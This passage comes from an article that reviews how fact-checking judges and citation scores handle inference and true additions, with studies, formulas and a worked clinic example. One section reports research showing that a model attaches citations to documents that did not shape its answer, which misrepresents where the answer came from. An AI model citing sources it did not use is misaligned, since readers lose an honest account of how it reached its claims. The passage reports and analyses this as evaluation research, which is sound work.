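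GPT-5-mini improved less overall, but it made large gains on descriptions written from structured records, such as a restaurant's listed facilities. On average, the share of its flagged words that people had also marked rose from 27% to 51%. It also found more of what people had marked, up from 58% to 64%, so it wasn't simply flagging less. Some of the original false alarms must have come from not reading the record properly.

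Writing out reasoning doesn't help every checker. ClearCheck scored 83.8 overall with or without it, although the mix of errors changed slightly.

The strongest judge models of late 2026 are much more capable than those in these tests, and few would miscount 14 volunteers. As models improve, limited ability should cause fewer false alarms. A strict standard would still cause them, because a more capable judge can apply it just as strictly.

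### Checking the steps

A check can also examine the reasoning itself. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) gives a judge model a fixed procedure for this. The judge splits a claim into smaller claims, looks in the source for evidence about each one, and labels each as supported, contradicted or neutral. It accepts the whole claim only if every part is supported.

Eliav and colleagues tested the procedure on 500 items from each of three datasets, half of them supported. It raised the accuracy of four reasoning models by an average of 3.8 points. OpenAI's o4-mini, for instance, improved from 73% to 80% on answers from search engines. The benefit came mostly from finding evidence. In a smaller test with eight models, splitting claims without asking for evidence slightly lowered average accuracy, while the full procedure raised it by 2.3 points.

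They don't report false alarms and misses separately. Their comparison with MiniCheck may also be unreliable, because they report an accuracy of only 56% for it on a dataset where Seo and colleagues report a macro F1 of 93. Cleaning the labels can hardly explain such a large gap, so the two teams may have run MiniCheck differently.

CLATTER's instructions don't make clear whether the judge should accept deductions. The judge must "identify the exact phrase in the document" that confirms each part of a claim. No phrase in the Leeds clinic's report confirms "Three quarters of its patients came from the city", and splitting the claim doesn't help. A judge applying this literally would call the claim neutral and reject it, while a more flexible judge would quote the two patient numbers, do the arithmetic and accept it.

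In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) check facts and deductions differently. Their dataset, REVEAL, contains 1,002 answers in which language models wrote out their reasoning, with 3,360 steps in all. People labelled each step as introducing a fact, drawing a conclusion or doing both. They compared the facts with Wikipedia passages and judged whether the conclusions followed from the question and earlier steps.

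A model that wrote out its reasoning about the clinic would pass such a check:

| Step | Question for the checker | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic treated 1,200 patients | Does the source support it? | Yes |
| 300 of them came from outside the city | Does the source support it? | Yes |
| So 900 came from the city | Does it follow from the earlier steps? | Yes: 1,200 − 300 = 900 |
| So three quarters came from the city | Does it follow from the earlier steps? | Yes: 900 ÷ 1,200 = 0.75 |

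The checker never searches the source for "900" or "three quarters". It can also show which step contains an error. If the model had misread the total as 1,500, the first step would fail, but the conclusion that 80% of patients came from the city would still follow from that total. If the model had read the numbers correctly but concluded that a quarter came from the city, only the last step would fail.

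This works only if the steps are available. If the model gives just its conclusion, the checker has to reconstruct the reasoning.

When Jacovi and colleagues tested checkers on REVEAL, the ranking depended heavily on what they were asked to judge. An NLI model with 11 billion parameters was the best at deciding whether a source supported a fact (macro F1 of 88.4) but the worst at deciding whether a conclusion followed (47.3), because it tended to reject valid steps. Google's much larger PaLM 2 scored 85.9 and 77.6 on the same two tasks. PaLM 2 and the other prompted language models tended to accept too many invalid steps.

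The NLI result is direct evidence that a checker that matches facts well can still penalise valid inference. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that training on simple factual claims doesn't prepare a model for complex logic. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current judges, but many products still use NLI models.

Checking each step separately also gave better verdicts on whole answers. PaLM 2's macro F1 was 61.9 when it judged an answer all at once and 76.4 when a program combined its verdicts on the steps. Across the four language models, however, the improvement came mainly from catching faulty answers. A single wrongly flagged step fails a sound answer, and the models' F1 for recognising fully correct answers stayed between 30% and 56%.

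Steps that introduce facts can also involve inference. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 steps that people had labelled as unsupported by the retrieved passages and found that 21 were true. For 13 of these, the passage was relevant, but the reader needed further reasoning or background knowledge, such as knowing which football teams play in Spain's La Liga. So a check that treats deduction as a separate category will still mark some inferences as unsupported.

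*SAFE* (2026), a more recent method for checking multi-step reasoning, has a similar weakness in how it prepares its test questions. It sometimes discards valid questions as unverifiable, including some with standard, well-structured reasoning.

### Rules that overturn the judge

Even when a judge follows every step, another part of the checking system may overturn its verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* traced the evidence for 293 claims through a complete checking system built on a 9-billion-parameter model. In a version of the test that made the evidence easy to find, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence either proved or disproved. The judge had received all the evidence it needed for 33 of them. In 15 of those cases it declined to decide, and in the other 18 it gave a definite verdict that the system's validation rules overturned.

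One of these rules requires that at least one passage support the claim by itself. In the study's example of a multi-step claim, three passages state that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is in France. Together they prove that Acme's founder was born in France, but none does so alone. A careful judge might rate each passage as inconclusive and correctly call the claim supported, and the rule would then reject that verdict.

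Some of the overturned verdicts were already wrong. In one case, the judge's reasoning showed that the evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day, but the judge entered "supported" as its verdict. The rule caught the inconsistency but replaced the verdict with another wrong one. On a set of real-world claims from the web, though, the rules lowered the system's accuracy by six points to 65%. Ten judge models from eight families, given identical evidence, also abstained on some claims and had some of their verdicts overturned.

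## What happens when only the judging rule changes

If the standard itself causes false alarms, the same judge should raise fewer of them under a looser rule. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on answers to general-knowledge questions. Such question sets come with short reference answers, and researchers often use a program to label a model's answer as hallucinated or not by comparing it with the reference. They then use the labels to rank hallucination detection methods, so a poor labelling rule can distort the ranking.

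### Two rules for one label

Let *a* be the model's answer and *R* the reference. The first rule flags the answer if it contains any claim *c* that the reference doesn't support:

$$H_{\text{strict}}(a) = 1 \iff R \not\models c \;\text{ for some claim } c \text{ in } a$$

The second rule flags the answer only if the reference contradicts a claim, or if a specific, checkable claim is false:

$$H_{\text{lenient}}(a) = 1 \iff \big(R \models \neg c\big) \text{ or } \big(c \in V \text{ and } c \notin T\big) \;\text{ for some claim } c \text{ in } a$$

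In both formulas, a result of 1 means "hallucinated", and ⊨ means the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim. *V* is the set of checkable claims, which state something like a name, date or number, and *T* is the set of true claims.

One question asks for J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, and the reference is *The Catcher in the Rye*. Both rules pass the title alone, and both flag a wrong title or the right title with a wrong publication year. One model gave the right title and correctly added that the novel came out in 1951. The first rule flags this answer because the year isn't in the reference, while the second passes it.

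Both rules allow deduction. If the reference were the two sentences about the Leeds clinic, "Three quarters of its patients came from the city" would pass under both, because the sentences give sufficient evidence for it. If the staff figure were correct, one rule would accept it and the other would reject it. So the experiment mainly measures the loss from forbidding true additions, not from forbidding inference.

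### Nine hundred answers

Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions need several facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers by the second rule, checking the reference first and then outside sources such as Wikipedia if the reference didn't settle the matter. A second annotator labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 90%. Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

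The first test used an NLI model with 11 billion parameters, trained on SNLI, MNLI and four other datasets. The model took the reference as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis, and flagged any answer with an entailment probability below 0.5. The annotator labelled 44.7% of Llama-3-8B's 300 answers as hallucinated, which leaves 166 sound answers.

| Model that wrote the answers | Sound answers flagged | Faulty answers passed |
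|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 155 of 166 (93.4%) | 1 of 134 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 175 of 186 (94.1%) | 3 of 114 |
| Mistral-7B | 138 of 147 (93.9%) | 2 of 153 |

The NLI model missed almost no faulty answers because it flagged 96% of all answers. Its agreement with the annotator was barely better than chance. Even at 0.01, the threshold that best fitted the human labels, it flagged 23% to 49% of sound answers and passed 24% to 37% of faulty ones.

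True details added to the answers may not explain all of this. In one case the reference is just "Joshua", and the answer begins "After the death of Moses, Joshua led the Israelites". A name alone doesn't entail that sentence. If the premise left out the question, as the description suggests, the NLI model could have rejected even a correct answer with nothing added. The 94% is therefore a poor guide to how often such a model would wrongly flag claims when checking them against a full document.

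### The same judges under a looser rule

Valjakka and colleagues then had seven judge models assess the answers using three prompts. The first prompt follows the first rule, defining a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and forbids outside knowledge. The second follows the second rule. It states that "absent from reference" isn't the same as "contradicted by reference", and lists five questions for the judge to work through before reaching a verdict. The third adds instructions for unusual cases, such as a reference that reads "Unknown", but didn't consistently improve on the second.

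The table combines the three sets of answers. The percentages are calculated from the error counts that Valjakka and colleagues report for the first two prompts.

| Judge | Sound answers flagged, first → second prompt | Faulty answers passed, first → second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% → 15% | 1% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% → 19% | 12% → 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% → 12% | 4% → 16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% → 5% | 27% → 65% |
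| Gemma-2-9B | 36% → 10% | 15% → 34% |
| GPT-5-nano | 34% → 13% | 12% → 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% → 11% | 11% → 14% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the two most capable judges, but the first prompt affected them very differently. On Llama-3-8B's answers, switching to the second prompt raised GPT-5.4's agreement with the annotator from a kappa of 0.306 to 0.779 and cut its false alarms from 110 to 20. Claude's kappa rose only from 0.712 to 0.764, and its false alarms fell from 27 to 17.

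This doesn't show that Claude was the better judge under the first prompt. Both models were instructed to flag whatever the reference didn't support, and GPT-5.4 may have followed that instruction more literally. The human labels follow the second rule, so a judge that applied the first rule perfectly would score badly against them. Nobody labelled the answers by the first rule, so we can't tell which model applied it better. Valjakka and colleagues don't claim to know why the two models differed.

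The looser rule also made all seven judges miss more faulty answers. A judge that flags everything absent from the reference will catch a made-up date without needing the correct one. Under the looser rule, it has to identify the date as false, apparently from what it learned in training, since the description of the experiment doesn't mention a search tool. Llama-3-8B performed worst, passing almost two thirds of the faulty answers.

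### Separating the rule from the prompt

The second prompt is also longer and more structured than the first, which could have helped the judges by itself. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the strict prompt and a short version of the lenient one. GPT-5-mini then judged all 900 answers with each of the four prompts. The table shows the share of sound answers it flagged.

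| Rule | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any unsupported claim | 53% | 64% |
| Flag only contradicted or false claims | 12% | 11% |

Changing the judging rule reversed 30% of the verdicts with short prompts and 34% with structured ones. Changing the prompt structure reversed only 4% under the lenient rule and 10% under the strict one.

The structured strict prompt says explicitly that paraphrases and claims entailed by the reference count as supported, but it still produced more false alarms than the short one. A ban on inference in the prompt therefore can't explain these false alarms, although the judge may have failed to recognise some entailed claims.

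Valjakka and colleagues also tested what the judge was objecting to. They took the 140 answers that both annotators had considered sound and had GPT-5.6 Sol cut each one to its core by deleting words, without adding, changing or reordering any. People who hadn't seen the judge's verdicts checked the results and rejected two, leaving 138 pairs of original and shortened answers. The average length fell from 48 words to 16.

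With the strict prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Forty-five answers went from flagged to passed, and four went from passed to flagged. One of the 45 included the statement that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, "which is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria". Others lost advice on training older dogs or a reminder that the speaker was an AI. In the paper's ten randomly chosen examples, the deleted text consists of background facts, general remarks and hedging, and includes no conclusions drawn from the reference.

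This is strong evidence that judges told to flag unsupported claims will flag true additions, but it is weak evidence about how they treat valid inference, because most of the references were a few words long and gave a model almost nothing to reason from. A full document would also contain much of what a good answer needs. For instance, only 9% of sentences in VeriGray's summaries depended on outside knowledge. More than a quarter of the 900 answers hit a length limit and stopped mid-text, and none was longer than about a hundred words. The judges disagreed with the annotator more on longer answers, so their error rates might be higher on full-length reports.

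Many of these flags would be right if the standard were faithfulness to the reference. Valjakka and colleagues say so, and they accept faithfulness as a suitable target for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents. They object when researchers set out to measure factual correctness but use labels that measure faithfulness.

### When the judge already knows the answer

Under the strict prompt, a judge is supposed to ignore its background knowledge. *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that judges have trouble doing this. The researchers collected correct summaries of news articles and inserted a short description after a name in some of them. For example, they described Belfast as "a city of the United Kingdom" in one version, which is true but wasn't in the article, and as "a city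 in America" in another. The dataset has 501 summaries with a true addition, 410 with a false one and 425 with none.

The judge had to decide separately whether each summary was faithful to the article and whether it was factually correct. A summary that adds true information should fail the first test and pass the second. The table shows how often GPT-4o put each kind of summary in the right category.

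| Method | True addition | False addition | No addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts alone | 41% | 95% | 51% |
| With three worked examples | 47% | 89% | 48% |
| Reasoning step by step | 22% | 94% | 73% |
| Searching the article, then outside knowledge | 44% | 83% | 65% |

GPT-4o was good at spotting false additions but poor at recognising true ones as additions. Step-by-step reasoning made it pass more of the clean summaries and recognise fewer of the true additions. This suggests reasoning made the judge more lenient as well as more careful. Greater leniency might also explain some of the improvement Huang and Lane found when judges reasoned first, though their judges also found more of the real errors.

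Qi and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's errors in the step-by-step test. In 19, it passed the summary because it relied on background knowledge or treated the addition as part of the article. In another nine, it called a true addition false for lack of evidence, and in the last two it made reasoning errors. One summary describes Scotland as a "home nation of the United Kingdom", but the article does not. When asked only for verdicts, GPT-4o judged the summary both unfaithful and false. When it reasoned step by step, it called the phrase "factual but irrelevant" and judged the summary both faithful and true.

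Not all of these verdicts are clearly mistakes. The prompt defined a faithful summary as one whose information the document entails or allows a reader to infer, without saying whether the reader could use common knowledge. Anyone who accepts "northern England" for the Leeds clinic might also accept that Belfast is in the United Kingdom. But a judge that passes additions based on facts learned in training will treat familiar and obscure places differently, and its verdicts will change with its training. Larger judges weren't reliably better. Among the Qwen2.5 models asked only for verdicts, the 14-billion-parameter model recognised 41% of the true additions and the 72-billion-parameter model recognised 18%.

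Searching for evidence helped somewhat. When GPT-4o checked the article first, then searched a collection of background facts for whatever was missing, it corrected its verdict on 11 of the 19 summaries it had wrongly passed.

### The rules in use

Jacovi and colleagues, who developed Google's grounding ranking, also found that results varied between judges given the same instructions. With the strict prompt that checks an answer sentence by sentence, Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged 5% of sound answers, GPT-4o flagged 17% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 35%. Claude was the strictest judge here, but a later Claude was the most lenient under the strict prompt of Valjakka and colleagues, so a judge's maker doesn't predict its strictness. Jacovi and colleagues dealt with this variation by choosing the prompt that worked best for each judge, then averaging the three judges' scores.

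The "indisputable evidence" rule is a little looser than its wording suggests. It exempts claims that need no grounding and counts the user's request as evidence along with the document. Each request also comes with an instruction to answer only from that document, so the outside facts that the ranking penalises are ones the model was told to leave out.

*The FACTS Leaderboard*, Google's wider set of tests, includes a web search test in which a judge model instead compares only the final answer with a reference answer. One question asks for the sum of three Olympic boxers' birth years. The answer, 5821, need not appear on any page about the boxers. This rule can't penalise a sound synthesis for being absent from the sources, but it would also pass a lucky guess.

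Two research projects from 2026 use more lenient or more divided standards. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that reads a language model's internal activity and lists the instructions the model appears to be following. Its formula counts a listed instruction as a hallucination if it has no match in the official list. However, a note exempts unstated instructions, such as "be polite", if people find clear support for them in the prompt, the context or the model's output. This exemption makes the standard much less strict than the formula alone.

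*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini et al., 2026), which tests models on questions about audio clips, divides claims by the evidence they need. A judge checks claims about the clip against a written description of it, and can search the web to check claims about the wider world. If someone asks about the violin technique in a piano recording, the model may correct the question or say that it can't identify one. Because the judge doesn't hear the clip, it could wrongly flag a correct description of a speaker's tone of voice if the written description was only a transcript.

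The table applies these rules and those of the commercial checks to the clinic. The entries are interpretations of the written rules, not test results, and a real judge could depart from them, as Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have done. The last column assumes that the staff figure is correct.

| Rule | Three quarters from the city | In northern England | Treated patients in the pandemic | Popular | 40 staff |
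|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, default tier | Lower score | Lower score | Lower score | Lower score | Lower score |
| Google Cloud | Pass | Unclear | Probably flag | Flag | Flag |
| Jacovi and colleagues, strict prompt | Probably pass | Pass if the judge thinks it trivial | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Microsoft | Pass | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Amazon, Standard tier | Pass | Unclear | Probably pass | Probably flag | Flag |
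| *RankJudge* prompt | Pass | Probably pass | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Gressel and colleagues | Pass | Probably pass | Unclear | Flag | Flag |
| Soi and colleagues | Pass | Pass | Pass if the web confirms it | Flag unless the web confirms it | Pass if the web confirms it |
| Valjakka and colleagues, second prompt | Pass | Pass | Pass unless known to be false | Pass | Pass |

Only Amazon's default tier clearly penalises the arithmetic. The other rules would allow it, so if one of those checks flagged the claim, the judge probably misapplied the rule or couldn't follow the calculation. The rules differ far more over common knowledge and probable conclusions, and several don't settle these cases. Microsoft's entries are mostly unclear because its definition could cover every unsupported claim or only those the source contradicts.

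The most lenient rule passes "The clinic is popular" for a bad reason. The second prompt of Valjakka and colleagues treats only specific details as checkable, and "popular" is too vague to count. A model could therefore avoid flags by being less precise. Google's ranking includes a test for evasive replies that guards against this, but the test applies to a whole reply and might miss one vague sentence in an otherwise useful answer.

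## Citation scores for answers that combine sources

Many assistants cite sources in their answers, usually with links at the ends of sentences. A check can then compare each sentence with only the passages cited for it, rather than everything the model read. Citations show readers where to look, but this kind of check can fail a sound conclusion in new ways. The model may have used two passages and cited only one, or it may have cited both under a scoring rule that handles joint evidence badly.

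### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed the standard behind most of these scores, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A sentence *s* meets it for a source *P* if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The hearer first fills in whatever the sentence leaves to context. In a conversation about George Harrison, "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

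The source in that example gives Harrison's date of birth, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age. Rashkin and colleagues still count the sentence as attributable. Their definition explicitly allows some reasoning over several passages, including arithmetic.

In practice, Rashkin and colleagues were stricter. They told annotators to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys, and to fail a whole answer if any part lacked support. When one document referred to "Veneman" and the answer to "Ann Veneman", three of five annotators rejected the answer. They also describe a source that gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, with the claim that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the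 cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues list this as a hard case without ruling on it, and leave users of AIS to decide how much synthesis to accept.

Professional writers often fail the strict version. Among summaries the annotators could understand, 54% of those based on journalists' article highlights passed, compared with 99% of those from a program that copied sentences from the article. One journalist mentioned that Blackpool were bottom of their football league, which the article didn't say but its readers probably knew. Other highlights may have referred to a photo or headline that the annotators couldn't see.

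The automatic version of AIS replaces the hearer with an NLI model, which tests whether the cited passages, joined together, entail the sentence.

### Two sources, one conclusion

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this into two scores for their benchmark, ALCE. *Citation recall* measures whether a statement's citations support it, and *citation precision* measures whether each citation is useful. Let *C* be the set of passages cited for a statement *s*, and let φ be 1 if the NLI model finds that the passages entail the statement and 0 if it doesn't. Then

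$$\text{recall}(s) = 1 \iff C \neq \varnothing \text{ and } \varphi(C, s) = 1$$

$$c \text{ is irrelevant} \iff \varphi(c, s) = 0 \text{ and } \varphi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations together still support the statement without it. A citation counts as precise if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. ALCE averages recall over an answer's statements and precision over its citations.

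Suppose passage A reports that the Leeds clinic had treated 1,200 patients by December 2024, and passage B reports that a clinic in Bradford had treated 900 by the same date. A model concludes that the Leeds clinic had treated 300 more patients than the Bradford one. Passage C describes the Leeds clinic's car park, and passage D is a newspaper story that repeats the Bradford figure. If the NLI model makes no mistakes, the scores are:

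| Passages cited | Recall | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| A only | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| A, B and D | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| None | 0 | None to score |

The first row shows that the rule doesn't penalise synthesis. Neither passage supports the conclusion alone, but removing either leaves it unsupported, so both count as precise. Passage A's score in the second row is harsh, since the passage supplies half the evidence, but a reader who followed only that link couldn't confirm the claim.

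The fourth row shows a real fault in the rule. B and D both give the Bradford figure, so the conclusion is still supported if either one is removed, and both are therefore marked irrelevant. Gao and colleagues didn't want to penalise extra citations, since people often cite several sources to make a claim more credible. Their rule allows this when each source states the whole claim, because each then passes alone. It penalises corroboration only when the claim combines sources. They acknowledge that the rule wrongly penalises citations that support part of a statement, and human judges disagreed with about a third of its "irrelevant" labels.

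The table also assumes that the NLI model can subtract. Gao and colleagues used a model with 11 billion parameters, trained partly on SNLI and MNLI. It agreed with people on 85% of recall judgments, but the benchmark doesn't cover multi-step or mathematical reasoning. Of the checkers that Jacovi and colleagues tested, an NLI model of the same size was the worst at recognising valid conclusions. If ALCE's model has the same weakness, it could easily give the first row a recall of 0, and both citations would then score 0 for precision too.

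Joining passages can also hide support that a single passage provides. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied ALCE's rules with a smaller NLI model. For 98 of 944 questions, the model scored at least one statement as supported by a single cited passage but not by all its cited passages together. The extra text may sometimes have undermined the statement, but the model could read only 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) at a time, so it may have missed the end of the evidence.

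Copying a source is the safest way to get a high citation score. When Gao and colleagues used the top search result as the answer and cited it as its own source, the answer scored 99.4 out of 100 for both citation recall and precision, compared with 73.6 and 72.5 for ChatGPT's answers. ALCE uses separate fluency and correctness scores to catch such copying.

### How much text a citation should point to

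A citation to a single sentence is easy to check, but conclusions often depend on several sentences. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models long documents divided into numbered chunks of one to 32 sentences, and asked for answers that cited the chunks. They compared only statements that cited about the same total amount of text. One-sentence chunks never produced the best citations, and chunks of four to eight sentences usually did. Citation quality was 2% to 97% higher with the best chunk size than with one-sentence chunks, with a median improvement of 40%. The correctness of the answers hardly changed.

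In one example, a model correctly answers a question about Alberic III. With single-sentence chunks, it cites the sentence that names him but leaves out the ones that establish the family relationship. With larger chunks, one citation covers both his name and the relationship.

Chunk size can change which model scores higher. Among statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-8B scored 0.54 with two-sentence chunks and the much larger Llama-70B scored 0.40. With four-sentence chunks, Llama-70B scored higher. Wang and colleagues suspect that fine-grained citations disrupt the synthesis that larger models are good at.

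Part of the gain may come from the metric, which counted a chunk as precise if it contained relevant information. Eight sentences are more likely to meet that standard than one. The models also determined how much to cite, and claims with 16 single-sentence citations may be harder to support than claims with two eight-sentence citations.

The evidence for a conclusion may be spread across several places. B, Conroy and colleagues (2025), in *Where did you get that?*, had three analysts judge source passages that a program had matched to summary sentences. The program seemed to do better when it could offer three separate sentences than when it offered one sentence with its neighbours. The likely reason for the difference is that a summary sentence may combine several source sentences, though the test covered only 30 summary sentences.

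Mody ran into the same problem when studying systems that condense their sources before the model reads them. Citations to one tool's summaries had a precision of 0.86 when checked against the summaries, but 0.12 when checked against the original sources. The method traces a summary to its source by looking for individual snippets that each entail it, so a summary that accurately combines two snippets can get no credit, as Mody acknowledges. The citations that failed against the original sources include both sound combinations and material the summariser made up, and nobody checked by hand how much there was of each.

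### When the support is in the answer itself

All of these scores require a citation for nearly every sentence. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that this requirement is a mistake and that entailment from the cited passages is a poor proxy for citation quality.

Their first objection is that the score ignores passages the model could have cited but didn't. A science-fiction film script may support a statement about inertia, but a physics textbook in the same search results would be a better source. An entailment score doesn't measure this difference. It can also be too low, because a citation that supports half a statement gets no credit even if no better source was available.

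Their second objection, which matters more for inference, is that some sentences don't come from the retrieved passages. A model may repeat the user's question, add something it learned in training or reason from what it has already written. In one of their examples, the model works out that "an Oreo without the filling has 21.6 calories". If the earlier sentences give the figures and cite their sources, the conclusion has nothing new to cite, but it would still get an entailment score of zero because it has no citation.

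To find out how common such sentences are, Xu and colleagues collected 1,200 responses. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models each answered 300 questions from retrieved passages. Three people independently labelled where each sentence came from:

| Origin of the statement | Share |
|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 87.0% |
| Earlier sentences in the response | 9.3% |
| The model's own knowledge | 3.1% |
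| The user's question | 0.6% |

Annotators agreed almost perfectly on these labels (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.98). But the 9.3% includes replies that no answer could be found, so it doesn't measure reasoning alone. The 87% probably includes some inference, since annotators used that label for any sentence that the passages fully or partly supported, which would include a conclusion that directly combined two passages. The share from the models' own knowledge may be unusually low, because the prompt told the models to use only the passages.

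For sentences from the retrieved passages, the annotators then suggested changes to the citations and rated the citations from 1 to 5. They didn't rate the other 13% of sentences. Xu and colleagues built an automatic score that follows the same steps, using GPT-4o to classify where each sentence came from. The table shows how closely three scores correlated with the human ratings of individual statements, with 1 being a perfect correlation.

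| Score | Judge | All statements that need citations | Only those with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic AIS recall | NLI model | 0.409 | 0.227 |
| LQAC recall, a graded support score | GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.329 |
| CiteEval | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.469 |

CiteEval is clearly the closest, but its broader view of citations can explain only part of its lead over automatic AIS. LQAC, like automatic AIS, measures support from the cited passages, and it closes more than half of the gap. LQAC differs from automatic AIS most obviously in using GPT-4o instead of an older NLI model. But it also allows partial support and gives full marks to sentences that don't need a citation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge.

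A stronger judge alone isn't enough. When GPT-4o judged each citation separately, the correlation was only 0.449, little better than the NLI model's. This would be expected if some statements need their citations read together, although the scores differ in other ways too. Xu and colleagues also found that agreement fell substantially when they removed the step that identifies where a sentence came from, which is better evidence for their second objection than the comparison between scores.

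This test favors CiteEval because the annotators followed the guidelines that CiteEval was designed to apply. Every score also performs worse in the last column, which leaves out sentences that need a citation but have none. Those sentences are easy to mark down, so the task is harder without them.

CiteEval avoids penalising inference by exempting it. If the Oreo calculation were wrong, the sentence would still be exempt, because it would still come from earlier sentences. A sentence the model had made up would also be exempt, because it would count as the model's own knowledge. The claim about the Leeds clinic's 40 staff wouldn't lower the answer's score, whether it was true or false. This is reasonable in a score for citations, but it makes CiteEval unsuitable as the only check on an answer. Someone still needs to test whether the exempt conclusions follow, as Jacovi and colleagues did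 for steps of reasoning. A chain of merely likely steps also needs testing as a whole, because support isn't transitive.

### A correct citation to a source the model didn't use

A citation can also get full marks when it misrepresents where a claim came from. For example, a model can name the capital of Germany from its training alone. If it then cites a document that names Berlin, the document supports the claim but isn't where the model got it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation, and they count a citation as faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and influenced it.

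The researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents. The model first answered real search questions with citations. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document and asked the question again. They counted how often the model repeated the phrase and cited the altered document for it.

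| Document that received the phrase | Cited for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The 12% is a clear sign that the model sometimes matches words when it chooses citations, because a bare phrase at the end of an unrelated document isn't evidence. The higher figures are harder to interpret, since a relevant document about penguins might support the answer once it contains the missing name, and the added phrase might have influenced what the model wrote. Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but the experiment measures how often the model cited altered documents, which doesn't establish how often its ordinary citations misrepresent where an answer came from. It also covers only one model, from 2024.

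In an answer that combines sources, a model could draw a conclusion from its training and then attach two sources that happen to support it. Citation recall and precision would be the same as if it had worked the conclusion out from those sources. This is harmless to a reader who only wants to know whether the conclusion holds, but it raises a question about honesty if the citations are supposed to show how the model reached it.

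### Scoring whole research reports

AI research tools now write long reports from dozens of web pages, and the most useful sentence in a report may not appear on any of those pages. Recent benchmarks mostly handle this by scoring facts and conclusions separately.

*ReportBench* (2025) is closest to the older method. It links each cited statement to its source and has a language model compare the two, while a separate procedure checks statements without citations. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) also tests whether cited sources entail the claims, but it measures synthesis separately. One measure compares the report's organisation and coherence with a human-written example, and another counts how many of the example's essential facts the report includes. *DEER* (2025) checks outside facts claim by claim and judges synthesis on the whole document, with guidance from subject experts.

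These designs judge a conclusion by more than its citation score, but they don't necessarily test whether it follows from the evidence. A report can be well organised, contain all the expected facts and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, come closer to testing this. They collected 360 reports, one from each of nine systems on each of 40 tasks, and wrote 1,099 criteria with human review. Of these, 144 concern evidence, 98 reasoning (including whether inferences are valid) and 67 synthesis. A judge model scores reasoning and synthesis by comparing two reports on the same task. It receives an outline of each report's claims, assumptions and supporting passages, and can have any important premise checked against the cited page.

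One CompareDR example is a report on Japan's elderly consumers, which concludes that total demand could stay stable until 2050 if higher spending per person makes up for a smaller elderly population. A search for that sentence in the sources would probably fail. CompareDR directs the judge to the useful questions, which are whether the population and spending figures are right and whether the assumptions are reasonable.

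The judge agreed with human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, but that agreement doesn't show that either the judge or the readers can spot an invalid inference. Reasoning and synthesis together make up only 20% of a report's total score, compared with 30% for evidence.

*Super Research* (2026) adds a measure that penalises a report for relying on one source throughout, because such a report only summarises that source. A report that copied one long article could score almost perfectly on citation precision but badly on this measure. The measure is a diagnostic and doesn't count towards the benchmark's main score. Drawing on many sources also doesn't guarantee that a report combines them well.

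### What Wikipedia forbids, and why

Wikipedia's long-standing policy against original research prohibits editors from combining material from several sources to state or imply a conclusion that none of the sources states. It allows routine calculations, such as adding numbers, converting units or working out someone's age, provided that editors agree the result is correct and reflects the sources fairly.

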